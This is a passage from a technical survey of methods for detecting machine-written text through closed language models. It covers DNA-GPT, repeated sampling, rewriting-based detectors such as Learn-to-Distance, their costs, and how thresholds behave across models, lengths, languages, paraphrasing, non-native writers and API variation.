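DNA-GPT tests whether one particular model wrote a passage, so the user has to know which model to suspect. Yang and colleagues report that when the model was known, DNA-GPT did consistently better than two trained classifiers of the time, GPTZero and OpenAI's own. Some of their human texts were scientific abstracts published on *Nature*'s website the same day. They chose new material because a model can continue a memorised text word for word, whoever wrote it. DNA-GPT therefore has the same weakness as curvature and Binoculars with texts like the US Constitution.

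Sampling settings also matter, because two continuations match only if the model samples the same tokens both times. In the "President" example with a flat tail, two independent samples would agree on the next token 21% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 38% of the time at 0.7. Over four such positions in a row, they would agree on every token 0.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2% of the time at 0.7.

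*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found this kind of sensitivity in an independent test. It used DNA-GPT to detect a model's text with that same model, generating continuations at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The results were "quite poor" unless the source text was sampled at a low temperature or from a narrow nucleus. The paper suggests that its set-up was too different from the one DNA-GPT was designed for, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector works in favourable conditions.

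Researchers who want a strong baseline give DNA-GPT information that a real user would rarely have. *ExaGPT* (2025), for example, gives it the original prompt and the temperature used to generate the text. A teacher might know the essay question but not the instructions a student added to it. Yang and colleagues found that the prompt generally helped, although DNA-GPT sometimes did best without it.

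The tests for *Glimpse* show what happens when the suspected model is wrong. Bao and colleagues ran DNA-GPT with GPT-3.5 on text from five commercial models. The table gives the AUROCs, first as an average of separate tests on news, stories and medical answers, then with all three kinds of text pooled.

| Source model | Separate tests | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.930 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4 | 0.845 | 0.775 |
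| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.850 | 0.787 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.911 | 0.838 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.753 | 0.711 |
| Average | 0.858 | 0.790 |

In the separate tests, DNA-GPT did best on ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-3.5, and worst on Gemini. But Claude 3 Opus, from another company, was easier to detect than GPT-4, so a shared developer is a poor guide to how well one model can substitute for another. When the texts were pooled, DNA-GPT's performance fell by 0.068, compared with 0.009 for curvature with the same scoring model. DNA-GPT apparently scores stories and medical answers on different scales, which is a problem for anyone who needs a single threshold.

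### Counting repeated samples

Another approach estimates the missing probabilities directly. The detector sends the model the passage up to a certain word, asks for the next word, and repeats the request $n$ times. If the word that comes next in the passage is returned $c$ times, its estimated probability is $c/n$. *Ten Words Only Still Help* (2024) uses such estimates in a detector called POGER, which passes them to a trained classifier in place of the probabilities a white-box detector would use.

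The precision of such an estimate depends on the true probability $p$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This standard error is small in absolute terms when $p$ is small, but detectors use log-probabilities, for which the relative error matters. Dividing by $p$ gives a relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, which grows as $p$ shrinks. The table shows the effect for 100 samples. Its last column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of $p$.

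| True probability | Expected count in 100 | Standard error | Chance of never appearing | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 37 | 0.048 | almost zero | 170 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.003% | 900 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 37% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 90% | 99,900 |

A token with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in a thousand samples, so it usually doesn't appear in 100. Its estimated probability is then zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add half a count, which raises the estimate to about 0.005 and the log-probability to −5.3. But all tokens that don't appear then get the same value, even if one has a probability of one in a hundred and another one in a million.

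Sampling works worst for the words that distinguish human writing. GLTR showed that human writers use more words from outside a model's top 100 predictions than models do. A token ranked below 100th can't have a probability above 1/101, because at least 100 other tokens are as likely or likelier, so on average it appears less than once in 100 samples. Sampling can confirm that such a word is rare, but it can't distinguish a slightly unusual choice from a very strange one, and it makes human text look more predictable than it is.

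The average log-probability over all the alternatives is easier to estimate, because common tokens contribute much of it. After "President", the true average is −2.24, and an estimate from the frequencies in 100 samples would average about −2.07. Repeated sampling, like Glimpse's estimated tail, can therefore be used to estimate $\mu$ but not the passage's own log-probability.

### Choosing which words to sample

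Another drawback of sampling every position is the number of samples required, which is 50,000 for a 500-token passage at 100 samples per position. POGER, as its paper's full title indicates, needs only about ten words and guides the sampling with a proxy, a second model that stands in for the closed one. The commands published with *Ten Words Only Still Help* set $n$ to 100 and $k$ to 10. If $n$ is the number of samples per word and $k$ is the number of words, a passage takes 1,000 samples.

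The standard error suggests why a proxy is useful. A word with a probability of 0.95 comes up nearly every time, and both people and models would probably have written it, so sampling it reveals little. A word with a probability of 0.0001 will almost certainly never come up. The samples are best spent on words that are unlikely enough to be informative but likely enough to measure. For the standard error to be no more than half the probability, with 100 samples, we need

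$$\frac{1-p}{100\,p}\le\frac14,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\ge\frac{1}{26}\approx0.04$$

An open model can predict which words have probabilities in a suitable range before the detector sends any queries. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the detector then measures the closed model's own probabilities by sampling. But with any fixed number of samples, some of the rarest words will be too improbable to measure, and the detector has to use the open model's probabilities for them or leave them out.

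Sampling also depends on the model continuing the text as asked. With the chat model that kept restarting the sentence about *Breaking Bad*, the counts would mostly have measured how often it restarted. Sampling makes sense only when the interface returns no output log-probabilities, because even a short list gives exact values for the tokens on it in one query.

### Asking a model to rewrite the passage

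Detectors based on rewriting have a model rewrite a text, and rely on the model changing machine text less than human text. They differ mainly in how they measure change. RAIDAR, from 2024, uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Others use a similarity score such as BARTScore, which a separate language model computes.

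When the prompt is missing, rewriting a passage has an advantage over continuing it. To continue a passage from its first half, a model has to predict what the second half is about. Rewriting avoids this problem because the model is given the whole passage. If the subject is a capybara that studies astrophysics, the rewritten version will be about one too, and the two versions will differ mostly in style.

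Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, explain geometrically why this works. They treat each text as a point in space, with machine texts confined to a smaller region. Rewriting moves a text $x$ to the nearest point in that region, $\Pi(x)$, plus a small random shift $e$:

$$R(x)=\Pi(x)+e$$

Rewriting moves a machine text only by $e$, because the text is already in the region, but it usually moves a human text further. Under these assumptions, the average distance between a text and its rewritten version is at least as large for human texts as for machine texts.

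Real rewriting is unlikely to be this tidy, so Zhou and colleagues also prove a version with weaker assumptions. It assumes that machine text has a lower intrinsic dimension than human text, as Tulchinskii and colleagues found with PHD, and that rewriting moves machine texts by only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible distance. The share of human passages that break the rule is then of order $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the difference in dimension. With $\kappa=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 0.03. Zhou and colleagues measured values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.026 to 0.285. The highest was for legal documents by GPT-4o, for which the formula gives 0.15 with the same $\kappa$. These estimated shares are rough because the formula leaves out an unknown constant.

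### Learning the distance

The best possible distance would be zero between two machine texts and as large as possible between a human text and a machine text. Anyone who had such a distance would already have a perfect detector, so Zhou and colleagues use it as a target for training. They define the distance with a language model $p_\phi$ whose weights $\phi$ they adjust:

$$d_\phi(x,x')=\left|\frac{\log p_\phi(x)}{|x|}-\frac{\log p_\phi(x')}{|x'|}\right|$$

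Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$, so the distance is the difference between the two texts' average log-probabilities. Training makes this distance larger for human texts and smaller for machine texts:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[d_\phi(x,R(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{machine}}\big[d_\phi(x,R(x))\big]$$

To check a passage, the detector generates four rewritten versions and averages their distances from the original. If the versions have average log-probabilities of −1.9, −2.0, −2.0 and −2.1, a passage at −3.0 has an average distance of 1.0 and looks human, while one at −2.1 averages 0.1 and looks machine-written.

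In this detector, the open model Gemma 2 9B does both the rewriting and the scoring. The closed model only supplies training examples, so the detector has as much in common with fitted surrogates as with DNA-GPT. It also needs human-written examples, and it uses log-probabilities, though not the closed model's.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on 21 kinds of text, from legal documents to sports writing. They trained it on about half of the subjects and tested it on the rest. For the three commercial models, the training text also came from a different model than the test text. Every detector in the table used Gemma 2 9B for scoring or rewriting, and the figures are average AUROCs.

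| Source model | Fast-DetectGPT | Rewriting, BARTScore | RAIDAR | *Imitate Before Detect* | Learn-to-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.639 | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.890 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.882 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.853 | 0.756 | 0.678 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.961 | 0.656 | 0.784 | 0.926 | 0.987 |

Measuring a fixed distance between a text and its rewrite worked no better overall than measuring curvature. BARTScore and RAIDAR did somewhat better than Fast-DetectGPT on OpenAI's models but much worse on Llama and Gemini. Learn-to-Distance did best on all four models, but it also had training that Fast-DetectGPT lacked.

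A second experiment shows how much the training contributed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote, polished or expanded human news, stories and Wikipedia passages. Learn-to-Distance averaged 0.986 over the 27 combinations of model, task and text type. The same distance formula without training averaged 0.630. *Imitate Before Detect*, which trains a scoring model but uses no rewritten versions, averaged 0.949. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from training, and using rewritten versions adds a smaller improvement.

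The figures for the competing detectors should be read with some caution. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC is 0.000 for stories polished by Gemini, which looks like an error given that it is 0.603 for rewritten stories and 0.918 for expanded ones. For GPT-4o, seven detectors have the same results on technical writing as on travel writing. Curvature also varies greatly with the scoring model, and Gemma 2 9B may be a poor choice. AUROC is the only measure, so the results don't show how many texts the detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

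### Comparing the costs

In the *Glimpse* experiments, DNA-GPT took 1,911 seconds to check three sets of passages, while Glimpse took 462. Bao and colleagues estimate that DNA-GPT also cost about ten times as much, because it generated ten continuations of each passage and output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens at the time. If a 500-token passage is cut in half, the model reads 250 tokens and writes 2,500, which costs as much as 5,250 input tokens. Glimpse needed only the passage's 500 tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, DNA-GPT would cost about 25 times as much as Glimpse.

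The developers of the rival method made this comparison, and most of the texts came from models other than the one DNA-GPT used. It is unclear whether they ran the n-gram score or the likelihood score, which is not available through a text-only interface. A 2023 survey by Yang and colleagues is more favourable, concluding that DNA-GPT performs better than other methods when the source model is known, but it isn't independent either, because it shares five authors with the DNA-GPT paper.

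Newer methods are designed to use fewer queries. *D&R*, a 2026 paper, shuffles the words within short chunks of a passage and prompts a closed model once to restore the original. The more closely the restored text resembles the passage, the more likely a machine wrote the passage.

The next table estimates how many input and output tokens it would take to check one 500-token passage with a closed model. It assumes that the provider charges for a prompt once, however many samples the user requests.

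| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Glimpse, with the old echo option | 500 | 0 |
| DNA-GPT, ten continuations | 250 | 2,500 |
| Sampling every token 100 times | 124,750 | 50,000 |
| Sampling ten tokens 100 times | about 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Four rewritten versions by the closed model | 500 | 2,000 |
| D&R | about 500 | about 500 |
| Learn-to-Distance, after training | 0 | 0 |

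If each sample needs its own request, sampling ten tokens takes 1,000 calls and about 250,000 input tokens. Learn-to-Distance avoids these charges because the user runs Gemma, but it still has to generate four versions, and Zhou and colleagues report a runtime of 6.5 seconds, almost the same as RAIDAR's.

The echo option that Glimpse needs has apparently gone, so its low cost no longer helps. For someone with no training examples, the realistic alternative to DNA-GPT is an open scoring model. On the same pooled texts, the GPT-Neo and GPT-J pair did much better than DNA-GPT (0.906 against 0.790) without querying a closed model.

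## How the methods hold up outside the test conditions

Most of the results so far come from favourable tests. These use unedited English passages and report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance. A real user has to choose one threshold and keep it while the source model, subject, length and writer vary. Restricted access to closed models causes some of the resulting errors, but others would remain even if every company published its models' full distributions.

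### Carrying a threshold to other models and subjects

Bao and colleagues set a threshold on ChatGPT's text and applied it unchanged to text from four other source models. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for each source model, with news, stories and medical answers pooled. The OpenAI scoring models used a geometric tail.

| Scoring model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
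|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 0.878 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.687 | 0.816 |
| Babbage | 0.918 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| Davinci | 0.922 | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.736 | 0.856 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.939 | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.928 | 0.797 | 0.891 |

The ChatGPT column is slightly flattering, because the threshold came from the same passages.

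The human passages appear to be the same for every source model. If so, the false positives stay constant, and all the lost accuracy comes from machine text that the detector missed. Half the passages are human, so each point of lost accuracy corresponds to a two-point drop in the share of machine text caught. That share was about 52 points lower for Gemini's text than for ChatGPT's with Babbage, and about 17 points lower with GPT-3.5.

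Without access to GPT-3.5, detectors lose its eight-point advantage over the open pair. That advantage came from GPT-3.5's strength as a scoring model, which an open model could also have. Babbage, another closed model, did no better than the open pair.

A change of subject caused similar losses. Bao and colleagues set the threshold on two kinds of text and tested it on the third. On ChatGPT's writing, all four OpenAI scoring models averaged about 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the open pair. On GPT-4's writing, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and the open pair reached 0.78. GPT-3.5 classified 94% of the story passages correctly but only 78% of the news passages. DNA-GPT got 57% right on ChatGPT's writing and 56% on GPT-4's, barely better than chance. kNNProxy also reduced the loss on unfamiliar subjects using an open model, so full access isn't the only remedy.

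### Short passages

A threshold that works for an essay can fail badly for a paragraph. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured this with open scoring models, so the detectors had every probability they needed. It tested log-likelihood and log-rank with GPT-2, and Binoculars with two Falcon models, on Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews.

Many detection scores are averages over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. Suppose a threshold gives a false positive rate of $\alpha$ at $n_0$ tokens, and the average score of human text is the same at every length. At $n$ tokens, the false positive rate is then

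$$1-\Phi\big(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens gives a 12% rate at 50 tokens.

With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. The false positive rate for log-likelihood fell instead, to 1.0% at 10 tokens. A scoring model assigns short passages a lower average probability, whoever wrote them, because it has little context for the opening words. The average log-probability of human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10.

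Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to about 5% at every length, but the detectors then caught very little of the short machine-written text. Binoculars caught 59% of machine-written text at 200 tokens and 11% at 10 tokens. Log-likelihood caught 36% at 200 tokens and 4% at 10.

Janga and Zhan also derive the length a detector needs. If human tokens have an average score of $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and machine tokens have $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, the minimum is

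$$n=\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sigma_0+z_{\beta}\sigma_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the share of machine text the detector may miss, $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are the matching normal values, and $\rho$ allows for neighbouring tokens being related. For log-likelihood to catch 80% at 5% false positives, they estimate about 1,100 tokens.

More access could help indirectly by allowing a better-matched scoring model. If that model doubled the gap between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, a detector would need a quarter of the text length. A ten-token passage would still be a poor sample of anyone's writing, whichever model scored it.

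Curvature may keep a steadier false positive rate than Binoculars as texts get shorter, although Janga and Zhan did not test it. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so human scores centred on zero should have about the same spread at any length. Machine scores would shrink in shorter texts, for example from 3 at 100 tokens to 1.5 at 25, so the detector would miss more machine text.

A threshold has to suit the kind of text as well as its length. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold for all three kinds of text wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human-written news passages.

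### Low false positive rates

In the Glimpse tests, the best scoring model depended on the false positive rate the user would accept. At rates between 1% and 10%, GPT-4 did best except on ChatGPT's text, where Babbage did best. Below 0.1%, Babbage was consistently ahead, and Bao and colleagues suggest it for uses that need few false positives.

The test set is too small to support that suggestion. It pools 450 human passages, so one false positive gives a rate of 0.22%, and any lower rate means no false positives. At false positive rates below 0.1%, each scoring model's threshold therefore depends on its highest-scoring human passage. Replacing a few passages could change the order of the scoring models.

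A detector that produces no false positives on 450 human passages could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 human passages with no false positives, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Even the 1% threshold depends on only four passages, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.3%.

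*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) used a more adequate sample of 5,000 human abstracts and set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 50 abstracts scored above it. Its detectors were trained classifiers, which need no probabilities from the source model. Across 23 versions of language models, the median detector caught 99.9% of text from the version it was trained on. Detectors did worse on other versions, and the loss grew with the statistical distance between the two versions (a rank correlation of −0.85). Access to closed models' probabilities would not solve this problem, because a classifier trained on an older model's text has learned that model's style.

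Better use of the available probabilities can make a large difference at 1%. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) observe that random sampling makes any single token's score unreliable. They found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores near the start of a passage fluctuate most. Their method adjusts each token's score towards those of its neighbours and gives the opening tokens less weight.

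In its simplest form, each token $i$ starts with a score $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for how machine-like it is. Each round of adjustment changes the score's log-odds by

$$2w\sum_{j}\beta_j(2q_j-1)$$

where $j$ runs over the token before and the token after, $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\beta_j$ is close to 0 near the start of the passage and close to 1 later. With $w=0.5$ and both $\beta_j$ equal to 1, a token at 0.4 between neighbours at 0.8 and 0.7 rises to 0.64. The full method uses four strengths instead of one, and learns them from labelled examples.

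On essays, this raised the share of machine text that log-likelihood detected at a 1% false positive rate from 52% to 78%, though the average AUROC rose only from 0.962 to 0.978. This version needs only input log-probabilities. With Fast-DetectGPT, however, the correction lowered the AUROC on Claude's essays from 0.75 to 0.59.

Loosening a detector's threshold lets weaker scores count as detections but allows more false positives. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text that people and models wrote together, notes that a looser threshold can't restore a signal that the collaboration has removed.

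### Non-native writers

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for some writers than its average. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL language test. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts that 18 of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

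*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes that work, gives low perplexity as the likely reason. The essays that every detector flagged were more predictable than the rest. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. Those detectors are now old, but simple, common wording is probable under almost any language model, so access to a closed model's probabilities would not remove the bias.

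In August 2026, Park, Jeong and Kim published a far larger test, *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers, both before and after professional editing. Of these documents, 104,752 date from before 2023, so it is reasonable to treat every flag on them as a false positive. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

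On the older originals, log-rank flagged 100%, log-likelihood 99.8%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. These rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors work, because they depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, this flags any document with an average log-probability above −5, which includes almost all ordinary prose. For Fast-DetectGPT, it flags any document with a curvature above 0, meaning one even slightly more probable than expected, although machine-written news typically has a curvature of about 3.

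The Binoculars result is even more doubtful. The listed conversion gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, but in the standard method a low ratio indicates machine text. Unless Park and colleagues also inverted the ratio, they measured the 0.0% at the wrong end of the scale.

The comparison between originals and edited versions is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's scores rose slightly, and it flagged 31.6% of the older documents instead of 25.2%. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 7.6% instead of 16.7%. (The change in average score does not depend on the threshold, but the change in the share flagged does, although Park and colleagues write that neither does.) Professional editing therefore made human text score as more machine-like on curvature, whereas richer vocabulary had made the TOEFL essays score as less machine-like.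 This is probably because editors mainly correct and smooth sentences, which makes them more predictable, while unusual words make them less predictable.

Neither test shows how often a detector would wrongly flag non-native writers at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which a school would need to know.

### Paraphrased text

Bao and colleagues also tested ChatGPT passages after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, had heavily changed either their wording or their order. The table gives the percentage of these passages caught with each scoring model at a 1% false positive rate. Every row except the last uses curvature.

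| Scoring model | Reworded news | Reworded stories | Reworded medical answers | Average, reworded | Average, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 48.7 | 65.3 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.0 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 32.4 | 13.6 |
| Babbage | 64.0 | 58.7 | 39.3 | 54.0 | 68.4 |
| Davinci | 16.7 | 48.0 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 12.0 | 24.9 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3.5, average log-probability | 0.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 30.2 |

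Before paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 separated ChatGPT's text from human text better than the open pair did. On reworded text, it caught half as much.

Bao and colleagues attribute the worst result, on news, to odd behaviour by DIPPER, which replaced common words with rare expressions and made the articles harder to read. They also observe that rewording and reordering generally affect larger models more. The rare words explain why average log-probability failed, since they make a passage improbable. They don't fully explain why curvature failed with GPT-3.5, because the open pair still caught 49% of the same articles and Babbage caught 64%. GPT-3.5 also does worse than the open pair when news is excluded, averaging 37% on reworded text against 52%.

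Another possible explanation is that DIPPER, not ChatGPT, produced the final wording. The passage then has a new source model, and GPT-3.5 loses the advantage of scoring its own output. This would fit the finding by Mireshghallah and colleagues that small scoring models work for a wider range of sources. Scoring each passage with DIPPER as well would test this directly.

The claim that Glimpse withstands paraphrasing is true only for some scoring models. Babbage led the open pair by 3.3 points on reworded text, but it was behind on stories. Each test had only 150 human passages, so a lead that small could easily be chance. Babbage's 17.5-point lead on reordered text is more convincing. Davinci was ahead on reordered text but well behind on reworded text, and GPT-3.5 was behind on both.

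Even the best result on reworded text is poor. In an earlier test, Fast-DetectGPT with open models caught 87% of ChatGPT's unaltered stories at 1% false positives, but only 65% of the reworded ones. Full access to the source model would not recover the lost detections if the paraphraser has replaced the words that carried the signal. A detector may still recover some of them. Wu and colleagues found that adjusting token scores generally improved detection of text rewritten by the paraphraser DIPPER, without changing the scoring models.

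### Other languages

Access to a commercial scoring model helped more consistently in other languages. Bao and colleagues tested ChatGPT's writing in six of them, with 150 human and 150 machine passages in each. The table gives AUROCs for curvature.

| Scoring model | Chinese | Russian | Urdu | Indonesian | Arabic | Bulgarian | All six pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.886 |
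| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.802 | 0.671 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.750 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.535 | 0.707 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 0.871 |
| Babbage | 0.981 | 0.767 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.963 | 0.895 |
| Davinci | 0.994 | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.991 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.977 |

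Pooling the languages did not lower GPT-3.5's score, while the open pair's score fell from an average of 0.925 to 0.886. GPT-3.5's scores were therefore comparable across languages, but it was scoring its own writing and may do worse on text from other companies' models.

Russian was the exception. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models had too little training in the language, but that seems unlikely because they did very well in Urdu and Bulgarian, which probably make up less of their training text. All seven scoring models had trouble with Russian, and six did worst on it, which points to the test passages as the cause. Each language was tested on its own kind of text, such as web answers in Chinese, encyclopedia articles in Arabic and news in Urdu, and the Russian passages came from a separate detection dataset. The effect of the language therefore can't be separated from the effect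 of the text type.

How people and models produce a Russian text can affect its scores. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) used four measures to compare texts produced under different conditions. Three measures, including one based on log-probability, rated texts from one condition as less AI-like than texts from another. The fourth, a language model acting as judge, ranked them the other way. Testing several kinds of Russian text with the same scoring model would show whether the weak result comes from the language or the dataset.

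Languages with little training text also need their own thresholds. In Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a trained classifier with a default threshold wrongly flagged 9.5% of 391 human passages, and 21.7% when given only 50 words. Resetting the threshold on human text not used in training reduced these rates to 1.3% and 2.3%. But detection of text from KazLLM, a model missing from the training data, fell from 78% to 33%. After further changes to the training and thresholds, the study added a second test, Binoculars with a small open Gemma 4 model. The combined detector caught 63% of the KazLLM text, with 1.5% false positives. The KazLLM detection rates are rough because they come from only 27 passages, but the improvement did not require a closed model.

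### Different answers to the same request

A company's interface can also return different log-probabilities for the same passage, which is a problem for any detector that relies on that interface. In their survey of model endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the log-probability of each possible next token fluctuated around an average.

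The cause is rounding. Servers process several users' requests together, and the mix affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the same prompt is rerun on open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying other prompts, on four kinds of processor, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. The probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over all the runs for about 90% of these tokens, but the variation reached 5 points for about 1%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny near 0 and 1. It also grew with the number of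 prompts processed together.

The small variation near 0 is less reassuring for detectors than it sounds, because they use log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the logits fluctuate by similar amounts at every level of probability. If one token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, the softmax formula gives

$$\text{change in }p\approx p(1-p)\,\delta,\qquad \text{change in }\log p\approx(1-p)\,\delta$$

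The table shows the result for a logit that changes by 0.1.

| Probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

The log-probability is least stable for rare words, which also matter most for telling human from machine text.

Much of this variation should cancel over a whole passage. In the earlier example of a 100-token passage, $\sigma$ was 13.4. If every token's log-probability fluctuated independently by about 0.1, the total would fluctuate by about $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, and the curvature by about 0.07. With a threshold of 2.00, a passage at 1.97 could therefore be classified as human one day and machine-written the next, while a passage at 1.5 would still be classified as human. The fluctuations may not be independent, though, and a large commercial model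 that runs on many processors could vary more than the models in this study.

Open models also show this variation, but someone who runs one on a single processor can largely avoid it by scoring passages one at a time or in fixed batches. Someone who uses a closed model through a company's interface can only repeat the request and average the results.

### Unannounced changes to the model

A change to the model itself is more serious, because it can shift every score in the same direction. Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and looked for sudden shifts in the average log-probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes.

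| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No provider confirmed a specific change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably harmless, as only the names of the tokens changed. Smaller changes may have gone unnoticed, because Chauvin and colleagues counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation. Their count of zero for OpenAI is therefore encouraging but does not prove that its models stayed the same. One of the changes on Azure, the service Bao and colleagues used for Glimpse, affected OpenAI's GPT-4o.

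Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. An open model protects a detector from silent changes only if the user downloads the weights rather than relying on a hosting company to run the model.

A small consistent shift affects the score more than random variation of the same size, because it adds up across tokens instead of canceling. Suppose an update raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 relative to its expected value. The total for the 100-token passage rises by 5 and its curvature by 0.37, while the curvature of a passage four times as long rises by 0.75. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold set for 1% false positives would then give about 2.5% for the shorter passages and 5.7% for the longer ones. A shift in the other direction would make the detector miss more machine text.

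These figures are illustrations. Neither Chauvin and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues ran a detector, and there appears to be no published measurement of how many verdicts change between identical requests or after an unannounced update. Researchers could easily measure both on an interface that returns input log-probabilities, by scoring a few hundred passages repeatedly over several months and counting how many cross the threshold.

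Users can also check for changes to the model themselves. The one-letter test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and on open models it could detect a single step of additional training. The test does not show how a change affects the detection of AI-written text, so after finding one, the user would have to rescore a fixed set of human passages and reset the threshold.
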